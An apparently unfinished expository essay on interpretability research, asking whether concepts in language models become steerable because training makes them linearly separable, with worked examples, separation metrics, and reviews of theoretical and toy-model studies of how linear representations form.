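# Linear separability of concepts during training, and whether it explains steerability

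## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, and simple geometric relations among them often match human concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) traces this observation to the word embeddings of 2013, which gave each word a fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Researchers have since found similar directions inside full language models for sentiment, truthfulness and the refusal of requests. The linear representation hypothesis is the general conjecture that neural networks represent many such features as directions.

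If a model represents a concept as a direction, one can steer the model by adding a vector along that direction to its activations while it runs. This can make its output angrier or more honest, for example, without changing its parameters. Steering works well in some cases and hardly at all in others, and most studies of it have looked only at finished models. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked at models partway through training. It reported that steering does little at first and begins to work later, at different times for different concepts, and linked this to concepts becoming "more linearly separable in low-dimensional space". The published version, *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, in November 2025.

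The researchers propose that training gives a model's internal numbers more structure, that this structure makes concepts linearly separable in few dimensions, and that separability makes the concepts steerable. For the last step, they report a strong correlation and suggest that steering may require a concept to be separable as well as present. The explanatory reading, that concepts become steerable because they have become separable, is a stronger claim and needs better evidence than a correlation.

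### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or a "hidden state" in many papers. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun studied, an activation has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

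Training adjusts the model's parameters over many thousands of steps. For a few open models, the developers have published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With these, anyone can feed the same sentence to the model at 10% and at 90% of its training and compare the activations.

Suppose we have activations from angry texts and from calm ones. The two sets are linearly separable if some flat boundary has all the angry activations on one side and all the calm ones on the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in 4,096. A linear probe is a classifier that looks for such a boundary. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights are usually fitted by logistic regression. A probe needs to be tested on fresh examples, because a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions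 can split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to be specially aligned. Perfect accuracy on the few hundred activations used to fit the probe is therefore uninformative.

Steering vectors usually come from a simpler recipe, contrastive activation addition, which both Braun and Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, put to the test. One of Braun's examples is a question about patience: would the model prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week? The experimenter makes two copies of the question, one ending in the letter of the impatient answer and one in the letter of the patient answer, and records the activation at that letter in a chosen layer. Subtracting the patient activation from the impatient one, and averaging over a few hundred questions, gives the steering vector

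$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i,y_i^+) - a(x_i,y_i^-)\right] = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the answers with and without the behaviour, $a$ is the activation, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two class means. Hence the name difference-of-means direction. Tan and colleagues shuffle which letter goes with which answer, since otherwise the vector might capture little more than "B minus A". To steer, the experimenter adds $\lambda s$ to the activation at the same layer, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the other way.

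To measure how well steering works, Tan and colleagues take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtract the logit of the answer that does not. They average this logit difference over the test questions at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line to the averages. The slope of the line is the steerability. For example, if the average rises in a straight line from −3 to 3 over that range, steerability is 2. If steering does nothing, steerability is zero, and if it is negative, the vector produces the opposite of the intended effect. They use logits rather than probabilities because softmax makes the relation between activations and output nonlinear, whereas a logit difference is more likely to change in proportion to the multiplier. Because the slope is fitted to averages, it can be positive even when the vector has the opposite of the intended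 effect on many individual questions.

Separation needs a number too. Project every activation onto a chosen direction, so that each becomes a single value, and compute

$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(v^+ + v^-)}},$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the means of the projected values in the two classes and $v^+$ and $v^-$ their variances. This separation index counts how many within-class standard deviations lie between the means. A related measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

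The measurements of separation and steerability both depend on the length of $s$. Along the steering direction, this length is the numerator of $d'$. A multiplier of 1 adds the whole of $s$, so a longer vector also shifts the activations further and, other things being equal, produces a steeper slope. Some correlation between separation and steerability is therefore likely to arise from how the two are measured, regardless of how models represent concepts.

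### A worked example in two dimensions

In a hypothetical model, activations have only two coordinates. The positive class has its mean at (1, 1) and the negative class at (−1, −1). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 5 on the first axis and 0.2 on the second. The classes form two long, thin horizontal clouds, with the positive class a little above the negative.

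The difference of means is (2, 2). The class means are 2.83 apart along this direction, and the standard deviation within each class is 3.54, nearly all of it from the first axis, so $d'$ is about 0.8. If the clouds are bell-shaped, the AUROC is about 0.71, and a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies roughly a third of the points.

Linear discriminant analysis, which for clouds of this kind finds the best linear classifier, corrects for the spread. It divides each coordinate of the mean difference by the variance on that axis, which gives weights of 2/25 = 0.08 on the first axis and 2/0.04 = 50 on the second. In effect it ignores the first axis altogether. The separation along this direction is

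$$d' = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{25} + \frac{2^2}{0.04}} = \sqrt{100.16} \approx 10,$$

and the halfway threshold now errors on fewer than one point in three million. The classes are almost perfectly separable, and the usual steering direction barely separates them. Braun draws the same situation, with two classes that overlap heavily along the line through their means although a tilted boundary divides them well. "Is the concept linearly separable?" and "is it separable along the steering vector?" are different questions, and a study has to tell us which one it measured.

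Steering can still work in such a case. Adding (2, 2) to a negative example moves it 2 units up the second axis, which is ten standard deviations and exactly the gap between the classes. It also moves the example 2 units along the first axis, but that is less than half a standard deviation there. If the later layers detect the concept from the second axis, the addition has its full intended effect.

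EleutherAI, an AI research group, has proved a general result of this kind. If some later part of the model reads the concept with a linear rule, and that rule predicts the concept's labels better than a constant guess would, then adding the difference of means always moves the rule's output in the right direction. Otherwise the rule would, on average, score positive examples no higher than negative ones, and under the usual loss functions such a rule cannot beat a constant guess. When nobody knows which rule the model uses, the difference of means is also the direction with the best worst-case effect. The theorem does not guarantee the size of the effect, and the later layers of a transformer are not linear. Still, a low $d'$ along the steering vector does not prove that steering will fail.

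Nor does a good classifier necessarily give a good steering vector. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compares two ways of finding a direction for truth in the LLaMA-2 models, logistic regression and the difference of means. The experimenters added or subtracted each direction, scaled so that by the probe's own reckoning the average false statement would become the average true one, and measured how far the model's verdicts moved, with 0 for no effect and 1 for a complete switch. With directions from statements about cities, applied in the 13-billion-parameter model to statements about Spanish vocabulary, logistic regression scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for the reverse. The difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90. Yet the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. (In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap for these same directions nearly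 vanished.)

The paper's explanation has the same geometry as the two clouds. If the model represents truth along the diagonal and an unrelated feature varies along the first axis, the best classifier is tilted away from that axis. Its direction therefore differs from the one along which the model represents truth.

### What "low-dimensional" can mean

The claim is about separability in a low-dimensional space, a phrase researchers use in at least three senses. In one sense, it means that the classes can be separated after projecting the activations onto a single direction, such as the second axis in the example. This describes only the concept, and the activations may still vary in thousands of other directions.

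The variance of the activations is a separate property from the separability of a concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on. If the first few components hold most of the variance, the data are low-dimensional in this sense. Effective rank is one way to count how many components matter. In the example, with equal numbers in each class, the first component holds 96% of the variance and runs almost exactly along the first axis, where $d'$ is only about 0.4. The data are nearly one-dimensional by this standard, but a different direction is better for reading the concept.

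She and colleagues extract their concept directions by applying PCA to differences between paired activations, which cancels much of the variation that the two members of a pair share. This makes their method less prone to this problem than pooling all the activations together. They also report that the first component's share of the variance grows during pretraining, but this does not show whether the classes separate.

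Then there is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies on a surface that may be curved. A coiled wire fills out three dimensions, but one number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on it. Low intrinsic dimension does not bring linear separability with it. Take a circle, which also needs one coordinate, and let the top and bottom quarters be positive and the left and right quarters negative: no straight line divides them. (Papers often shorten intrinsic dimension to "ID", the abbreviation She and colleagues use for their Intervention Detector, an unrelated method of extracting concept directions and scoring activations against them.)

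*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) computes both kinds of dimension for each layer and treats them as different geometric properties. In practice, the two differ widely. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compares models of different widths, where width is the number of coordinates in an activation. Intrinsic dimension grows very slowly with width, while the number of principal components needed grows almost one for one. The activations of a wide model can therefore count as low-dimensional or high-dimensional, depending on which measure is used.

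### What each link would need as proof

Showing that training gives activations more structure requires choosing a measure of structure in advance and tracking it across checkpoints, starting from a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the structure came from training and how much came from the architecture or the input text.

The step from structure to separability needs more support, because "structure" and "separability" can easily become two names for one measurement. The best evidence comes from experiments that construct the training data, so that the experimenter can include or leave out the feature thought to be responsible. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a one-layer transformer. In its training data, statements tend to appear alongside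 others of the same truth value, so a model can predict later tokens better by tracking whether the text it is in is true or false. The network memorises individual facts within a few steps, but takes longer to learn to separate true from false linearly.

To test whether separability explains steerability, one would ideally change how separable a concept is while holding the rest of the model fixed, and see whether steering changes too. One also has to rule out the possibility that the concept is present in a layer's activations but the computation from that layer to the output does not use its direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) documents a similar case in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Five families of factual concepts were present there but not aligned with the output, and steering them had no effect. Presence is a weaker condition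 than linear separability, so this case alone does not refute the claim. But it makes output alignment, the degree to which a direction favours the intended tokens once it reaches the unembedding, a rival explanation for why steering works when it does.

Another difficulty for checkpoint studies is that almost everything about a model improves as it trains, and two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither influences the other. For example, She and colleagues list their base model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, at fifteen points in pretraining. Accuracy rises from 37.8% to 47.3% and correlates at about 0.94 with the share of training completed. If steerability tracked training time equally well, and its fluctuations around the trend were unrelated to those in accuracy, the two would still correlate at 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. Science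 accuracy would then appear to predict steerability only because both rise during training.

Researchers can get around the problem in several ways. They can test whether separability and steerability jump between the same neighbouring checkpoints, rather than whether both end up higher than they began. If the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, however, this test cannot show which jumped first. They can also test whether concepts that separate early become steerable early. Or they can compare concepts at a single checkpoint, which removes training time from the comparison. The drawback is that concepts differ in many ways besides separability, such as how often they occur in the training text and how directly they affect the choice of the next token.

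## Theory: why next-token training should give concepts linear directions

Language models are trained to give more probability to the token that comes next. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly adjusting the parameters in the direction that reduces the prediction error fastest. The objective doesn't specify how a model represents concepts, so the model could arrange them in any way that its last step can decode. That step is a softmax over the inner products of the final activation with one fixed vector per token. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) argues that this simple step, combined with gradient descent, pushes concepts toward linear directions.

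### A language made of on–off concepts

Jiang and colleagues replace language with a list of binary concepts. Each token stands for one complete setting of the list, so anyone who sees the token can read off every concept: "king" is royal and male, "woman" is neither. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, and the model has to give "king" and "queen" the right probabilities. The concepts may depend on one another, as gender and occupation do in real text. The predicted probability of token $y$ after context $x$ is

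$$\hat p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is a vector for the context and $g(y)$ a vector for the token. In a transformer, $f(x)$ would be the final activation and $g(y)$ the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The paper leaves out the transformer itself and lets training move every $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ freely, like entries in a lookup table.

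To see whether gender is linear, take pairs of tokens that differ only in gender and subtract one vector from the other: $g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$, $g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})$ and so on. Gender is linear if all these differences point in exactly the same direction, whatever their lengths. The same test applies to pairs of contexts. (The paper's term for such a difference is "steering vector", but it studies the angles between them and does not add them to a running model.)

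### Constant odds give a constant offset

When we divide one softmax probability by another, the denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\hat p(\text{king}\mid x)}{\hat p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big).$$

Suppose the odds of male to female are 3 to 2 in every context that leaves gender open. The right-hand side is then log 1.5, or about 0.41, for all of these contexts. The same holds for "man" and "woman". Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between $g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$ and $g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})$ has an inner product of zero with every such context vector. The two vectors therefore have the same projection onto the space those context vectors span. Within that space, switching gender adds the same offset regardless of the other concepts.

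The odds are constant if gender is independent of every other concept and the model has learned the true probabilities. In real text, the odds usually vary. For example, "The midwife is a" and "The admiral is a" both leave gender open, but the odds are very different. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which may contain more than one direction.

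The argument has two other gaps. It does not apply when the context determines gender, because one of the two probabilities is then zero and its logarithm is undefined. And if both genders are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, so the shared offset in the spanned space is the zero vector, which has no direction.

### What gradient descent adds

In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found linear concepts even when the odds varied from context to context, so constant odds could not fully explain the linearity. They turned to the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to settle on one particular solution when many fit the data equally well.

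The contexts that settle gender now do the work. Let $w_1$ be the vector of a context that settles it as male, $w_0$ the vector of one that settles it as female, and $v = g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$. After the male context, the ratio of "queen" to "king" should be zero, and the model's ratio is $\exp(-w_1\cdot v)$. After the female context, the ratio of "king" to "queen" should be zero, and the model's ratio is $\exp(w_0\cdot v)$. Training therefore has to shrink

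$$L = e^{-w_1\cdot v} + e^{\,w_0\cdot v}.$$

No finite $v$ makes this zero, so $v$ keeps getting longer. Each step of gradient descent adds to $v$ a small multiple of

$$e^{-w_1\cdot v}\,w_1 \;-\; e^{\,w_0\cdot v}\,w_0 .$$

Every step is a mixture of $w_1$ and $-w_0$. If $v$ does worse on one context, that context has the larger exponential, so its vector gets more weight in the step until the two contexts balance. An earlier theorem about classifiers implies that the direction of $v$ converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearer of the two contexts as far as possible on its correct side. The updates to the difference between "man" and "woman" are also mixtures of these two vectors, so the difference converges to the same direction wherever it started.

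This is the paper's result for fixed context vectors. If the context vectors are also trained, and all vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the token differences still become parallel, and the context difference $w_1 - w_0$ lines up with them.

That alignment directly affects steering. Adding $\lambda(w_1 - w_0)$ to the unembedding's input changes the logit of "king" minus the logit of "queen" by exactly $\lambda(w_1 - w_0)\cdot(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen}))$. The change is linear in $\lambda$, and its slope, the steerability, is the inner product of a direction found from contexts and a direction found from tokens. At this last layer, steerability therefore depends only on output alignment and the lengths of the two vectors. The separation index also depends on the spread within each class, which does not appear in the formula.

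Parallel differences do not guarantee separability either. Even if every male context sits at the same displacement from its female counterpart, the two classes can still overlap, because other concepts may vary along the same direction. Jiang and colleagues also show that statistically separate concepts get perpendicular directions if the model has learned the right probabilities and its context and token directions match. When differences are parallel and separate concepts are perpendicular, projecting onto the gender direction removes the other concepts, so the two classes separate. With parallel differences alone, a probe would have to find a boundary tilted relative to the gender direction, which may not exist.

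The theorems describe a limit after infinitely many steps. With fixed contexts, each step shrinks exponentially as $v$ grows, so $v$ lengthens only about as fast as the logarithm of training time, and traces of its starting direction fade slowly. The loss $L$ covers just one concept, in contexts that settle that concept and no other, whereas full next-token prediction combines many such losses. In the paper's three-concept example, training only on contexts that settle the first two concepts leaves their directions entangled, so the second concept's direction depends on whether the first is on. Training on a wider range of contexts separates the two directions.

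### Simulations and LLaMA-2

To test the theory on data that fit its assumptions, Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven dependent concepts, hid some of the values and trained vectors, with one coordinate per concept, to predict all of them. Average cosines between differences for the same concept ranged from 0.971 to 0.997, whether the researchers compared tokens with tokens, contexts with contexts or tokens with contexts. The cosines rose rapidly as the loss fell. Linear structure also survived when some contexts or concept combinations never appeared, and held up reasonably well when there were fewer coordinates than concepts. So the mechanism is enough to produce linear structure when language has the assumed form, but these simulations can't show that real language has it.

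For a real model, they used LLaMA-2-7B. They took 150 random passages in each of four language pairs, such as French and Spanish, from a collection of translated books, and averaged the difference between the two languages' context vectors. They compared this difference with the token directions of 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had compiled earlier. The French–Spanish context direction aligned better with related token concepts than with unrelated ones, as the theorem requires. The cosines were well below those in the simulations, which the paper attributes to the complexity of language and to abstract concepts that may not fit in one dimension. Because the check used only a finished model, it cannot show whether gradient descent produced the alignment in the way the proof describes.

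### Why concepts arrive one after another

She and colleagues found that different concepts became steerable at different times. A theory that describes only the end of training cannot explain this, but an older theory of learning speed might. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that learns which properties belong to which items, for example that canaries fly, salmon swim and oaks have bark. The network multiplies its input by one matrix to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that by a second matrix to get its output. Because it has no nonlinear step, a single matrix could compute anything the two compute together, but it would learn very differently.

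Singular value decomposition breaks the table of items and properties into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among items with a contrast among properties. For example, one mode separates animals from plants and links that contrast to moving versus having roots, and another separates birds from fish. The singular value $s$ measures how much of the data the mode accounts for. If the weights start small, the learning rate is low and the inputs are uncorrelated, each mode grows on its own, and its strength $a$ in the network obeys

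$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Growth is proportional to the strength already present, because the update to each matrix is scaled by the other matrix. A mode therefore stays near zero for a long while, rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Starting from a tiny strength $\varepsilon$, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of its final value after a time

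$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon},$$

which is roughly inverse to the singular value.

Suppose the animal–plant mode has $s = 4$, the bird–fish mode has $s = 1$, both start at 0.001, and $\tau$ is 100 passes through the data. The animal–plant mode reaches 90% of its final strength after about 131 passes and is within 0.001 of it after 207, when the bird–fish mode is at only 6%. The bird–fish mode passes 10% at 235 passes and 90% at 455, and comes within 0.001 of its final strength at 691. For about a hundred passes, the network separates animals from plants almost fully but barely separates birds from fish. With a single matrix instead of two, both modes would reach 90% together, after 230 passes.

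Each item's hidden activation has a coordinate for each mode, proportional to $\sqrt{a}$. So as the bird–fish mode grows from 6% to full strength, the hidden distance between canary and salmon along that mode grows about fourfold. If the hidden layer has a fixed amount of noise, the separation index also grows fourfold. Without noise, bird and fish are linearly separable as soon as $a$ is above zero, so the theory describes when a distinction becomes large, which may be later than when it first becomes separable.

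In the same equations, the second matrix also has a factor of $\sqrt{a}$ for each mode, so a push of fixed size along the bird–fish direction in the hidden layer changes the output in proportion to $\sqrt{a}$. Separation and steerability therefore rise together, because the same mode grows in both matrices. Across checkpoints of this network, the two would be almost perfectly correlated even though separation does not make the network steerable.

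### From items and properties to contexts and tokens

For a language model, the corresponding table records which tokens follow which contexts. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) analyses training on such a table and finds that the scores of a well-trained model split into two parts. A sparse part encodes how often each token follows each context. A low-rank part, which comes to dominate, depends only on whether a token ever follows the context. Contexts that allow similar sets of next tokens therefore come to have similar directions, regardless of how often each token occurs. The reason is similar to the one in Jiang and colleagues' theorem. To bring an impossible token's softmax probability close to zero, the model has to keep lowering that token's score.

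Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, apply this to concepts. They build a matrix with a 1 wherever a token can follow a context and a 0 elsewhere, subtract each column's average, and compute the singular value decomposition. In a small language of sentences such as "The organism that lives in water is", the leading mode separates animals from plants and the next separates mammals from other animals. They show that their simplified model of training has the same dynamics as Saxe and colleagues' network, so each mode appears suddenly, at a time inversely proportional to its singular value. The proof uses squared error instead of the cross-entropy loss that language models use, and it lets context vectors move freely. A two-layer transformer trained on the toy sentences nevertheless learned in the expected order. It separated animals from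 plants by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data) and learned distinctions like living in water between epochs 40 and 200.

But a mode need not match a human concept. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis used simplified versions of real text, with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts, single modes were mostly uninterpretable. Recognisable categories, such as past-tense verbs and proper names, appeared only when they combined the signs of five to seven modes. Such a category occupies a wedge of the space, which a single flat boundary may not separate from everything else. The theory gives an arrival time for each mode, but a concept like anger could draw on many modes and would then have no single arrival time.

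Word2vec, the method behind the king-and-queen embeddings of 2013, permits a more complete calculation. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a close polynomial approximation. They showed that training then factorises the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

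where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. An entry is zero if the two words co-occur only as often as chance would have it. Starting from tiny vectors, the model learns the leading modes of this matrix one at a time. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the approximation closely followed real word2vec, and the leading modes corresponded to topics.

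Each new mode also adds a dimension, so the effective rank of the embeddings rises in steps until the available coordinates run out. If language models trained in the same way, their representations would be low-dimensional early in training because they start near zero and the model has learned few modes. Further training would add dimensions rather than compress an initially high-dimensional representation.

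Co-occurrence does not always produce straight lines, either. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the parallelogram of king, queen, man and woman to on–off variables that are only weakly correlated. How often two months appear together, however, depends mainly on the interval between them, and the paper proves from this that the months form a circle, with coordinates that vary like the sine and cosine of the time of year. It also reports the same circle in word embeddings and in a large language model. A line through the circle can separate winter from summer, but no line can put March and September on one side and June and December on the other. A weaker component, which goes through two cycles a year, does separate those pairs. The definition that Jiang and colleagues use does not apply to "month",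 because it is not an on–off concept.

### Alignment that stops short or fades

The cosines in Jiang and colleagues' theorems tend to 1. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved for the whole course of the same cosine in a linear network and got a less tidy answer. Their data have two concepts, shape and colour. They take the difference between squares and circles among red items, take it again among blue items, and call the cosine between the two differences $\alpha$. At the end of training it is

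$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu$ compares variation that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour with variation due to shape alone, $\nu_x$ in the inputs and $\nu_y$ in the targets. If both are 0.5, the final cosine is 1/3, an angle of about 70 degrees. Only if one of them is zero does the cosine reach 1. Labels written by hand can make $\nu_y$ zero, but the researchers note that it may be far from negligible in next-token prediction, where the target is a random draw from the tokens that could follow.

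Imperfect alignment can make a probe trained on one colour less accurate on another. Suppose blue squares and blue circles lie four standard deviations apart, with equal spread in every direction. A probe trained on red items would misclassify about 2% of the blue ones if $\alpha$ is 1, and about 25% if $\alpha$ is 1/3, according to the formula that Yang and colleagues derive. Shape can be equally separable within each colour in both cases.

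The cosine can also overshoot its final value and later fall back. This happens when shape dominates the data and the cosine starts below that final value. The smaller the initial weights, the higher the peak and the longer the cosine stays near 1. A training run of ordinary length could end while the cosine is still near 1, which would make the alignment look permanent.

Neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues reported in image classifiers in 2020, would be a more drastic loss of structure. If a classifier has equally common classes and trains until its error is practically zero, the final activations of each class shrink to a point and the points become equally far apart. Cars end up as far from trucks as from dogs. With tokens as classes, the difference between "king" and "queen" would be perpendicular to the difference between "man" and "woman", so there would be no shared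 gender direction. Yet any grouping of the points, even an arbitrary one, would be linearly separable. Pushing the activation for "queen" in the direction from the average female point to the average male point would raise the scores of "king" and "man" equally. Steering would then change the gender but lose the rest of the meaning, even though gender is perfectly separable.

Language models do not come close to meeting those conditions. An equidistant arrangement needs nearly as many dimensions as classes, so a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens cannot be arranged this way in 4,096 dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) adds that token frequencies are very uneven, that the same context can have several continuations, and that training stops well before the error reaches zero. Even so, its measures of collapse increased with model size and training across hundreds of models.

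Ambiguity about the next token may also do less to prevent the equidistant pattern than it seems. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that long contexts almost never recur, so nearly every one has a single next token in the training data. They trained small transformers on 800 examples in which each of eight combinations of colour and shape had its own label. In the largest model, examples that shared a colour or a shape had similar activations at epoch 30. By epoch 10,000 this similarity had weakened, and the activations were approaching the equidistant pattern. Language models usually see most of their training text only a few times, which suggests that they stay nearer the early phase, but the experiment does not show how far a large model moves towards the equidistant pattern before training ends.

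### How far the proofs reach

The strongest results concern how final activations combine with token vectors, but most steering takes place many layers earlier. In principle, a network could scramble a middle layer in a nonlinear but reversible way and undo it in later layers without changing the loss. The residual stream makes this less likely because it carries the contents of middle layers to the output by addition, but Jiang and colleagues do not prove that it rules this out.

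Yang and colleagues analyze deeper linear networks by assuming that all layers grow in balance. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 in the inputs and 0.9 in the last hidden layer, their formula gives 0.68 halfway up. Real networks are nonlinear, and the researchers prove that in very wide two-layer networks, applying either of two common kinds of nonlinear function never directly strengthens a positive alignment and generally weakens it. They checked this in Google's Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the final activations. Alignment rose for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, such as English versus Spanish, and probe accuracy on new word pairs rose by about one percentage point on average. The result supports their claim about nonlinear functions, but it comes from one late layer of a model that had already been trained.

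Behaviours such as honesty are harder to explain, because no token is honest in itself. "Yes" can be truthful in answer to one question and a lie in answer to another. Tan and colleagues' multiple-choice tests shuffle the answer letters, so no difference between two token vectors can represent patience, and the theorem about token pairs does not apply. If patience has a direction, it must come from how the model represents the context before it picks a letter. In Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer transformer, tracking truth improved prediction, which suggests how such a direction might form.

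## Controlled experiments: when and for which concepts linear structure forms

Ravfogel and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on four-token examples, each containing two subject-attribute pairs, like "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, so style and wording don't distinguish true examples from false ones.

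A network that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and use the result to predict the last token. If the first pair is true, it can be sure of the second attribute, and if not, it should spread its bets. When there are many attributes, this check saves, on average,

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example. That is a full bit at $\rho = 0.5$ but only 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, the setting for the main experiments.

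To check whether real text has this regularity, the researchers used 2,913 news articles with labels for about 71,000 events. About 2.1% of the events are labeled "certainly did not happen", and two events from the same article both have this label about twice as often as they would by chance. This is indirect evidence at best, because an article that correctly denies an event has not made a false statement.

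### Facts first, truth later

The main network has one single-head attention layer, followed by layer normalization, which rescales every activation to the same length. It learns 512 subjects and 512 attributes. During training, the researchers fitted logistic regression probes to its activations, using equal numbers of true and false examples.

Within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the network had memorised the facts. It also gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 in false examples, where that attribute almost never came next. Truth became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the network became less confident in its predictions on false examples.

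Linear separation took longer to appear when falsehoods were rarer. It still appeared at $\rho = 0.999$, but never at $\rho = 1$, where the training data contain no falsehoods.

It is less clear that truth becomes separable because falsehoods co-occur. In a simpler version of the network, whose attention is fixed to weigh all tokens equally, truth becomes separable even at $\rho = 1$, when every example is true. With trainable attention at $\rho = 1$, the network learns to ignore the first pair, which removes the information a probe would need. Falsehoods may therefore matter because training on them keeps the network attending to the first pair. The experiments varied how common falsehoods were but always gave both pairs in an example the same truth value. A natural control would make the two truth values independent.

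### How normalization makes truth linear

In the simpler network, the attention layer adds the correct attribute and subtracts the subject when it reads a subject, and adds the matching subject and subtracts the attribute when it reads an attribute. With "France, Paris", the first token contributes Paris minus France and the second contributes France minus Paris, so they sum to zero. "France, Rome" leaves Paris minus France plus Italy minus Rome.

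Before normalization, no linear boundary can separate true pairs from false ones, because the activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute. The true pairs "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" together contain the same parts as the false pairs "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any linear score therefore has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

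Normalization removes this obstacle. Suppose all the terms have strength 1. At the attribute token, a true pair leaves two coordinates equal to 1, one for the token and one for its position, so the activation has length $\sqrt{2}$. Because attention averages over two tokens, a false pair leaves four more coordinates of size ½, so the length is $\sqrt{3}$. After dividing by the length, the position coordinate is 0.71 for every true pair and 0.58 for every false one, so a threshold at 0.64 separates them perfectly.

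The shorter length also makes the network more confident after a true pair, because normalization divides the scores of possible next tokens by a smaller number, which widens the gaps between them. The difference in length thus produces both the linear separation and the change in behaviour, so the two would appear together in training even though neither causes the other.

Steering along this boundary would fail. The output scores don't depend directly on the position coordinate, so adding to it after normalization would not change them. Adding to it before normalization would raise the probe's truth score for the pair, but it would also lengthen the activation and make the network less confident, as it is after a false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it follows from their equations. Other separating directions in the same network might steer it.

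The order of learning follows from the gradients. In a further simplified model, the first step of gradient descent stores the facts. Because normalization fixes the total length, the network can then raise the correct attribute's share of it by shrinking everything else, so the second step begins to subtract the subject. A third step, on the prediction of the last token, adds the attribute terms. This differs from the staged learning that Saxe and colleagues describe, where modes grow independently, because here truth can't become linearly separable until the network has stored facts to compare.

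### The same measurements in larger models

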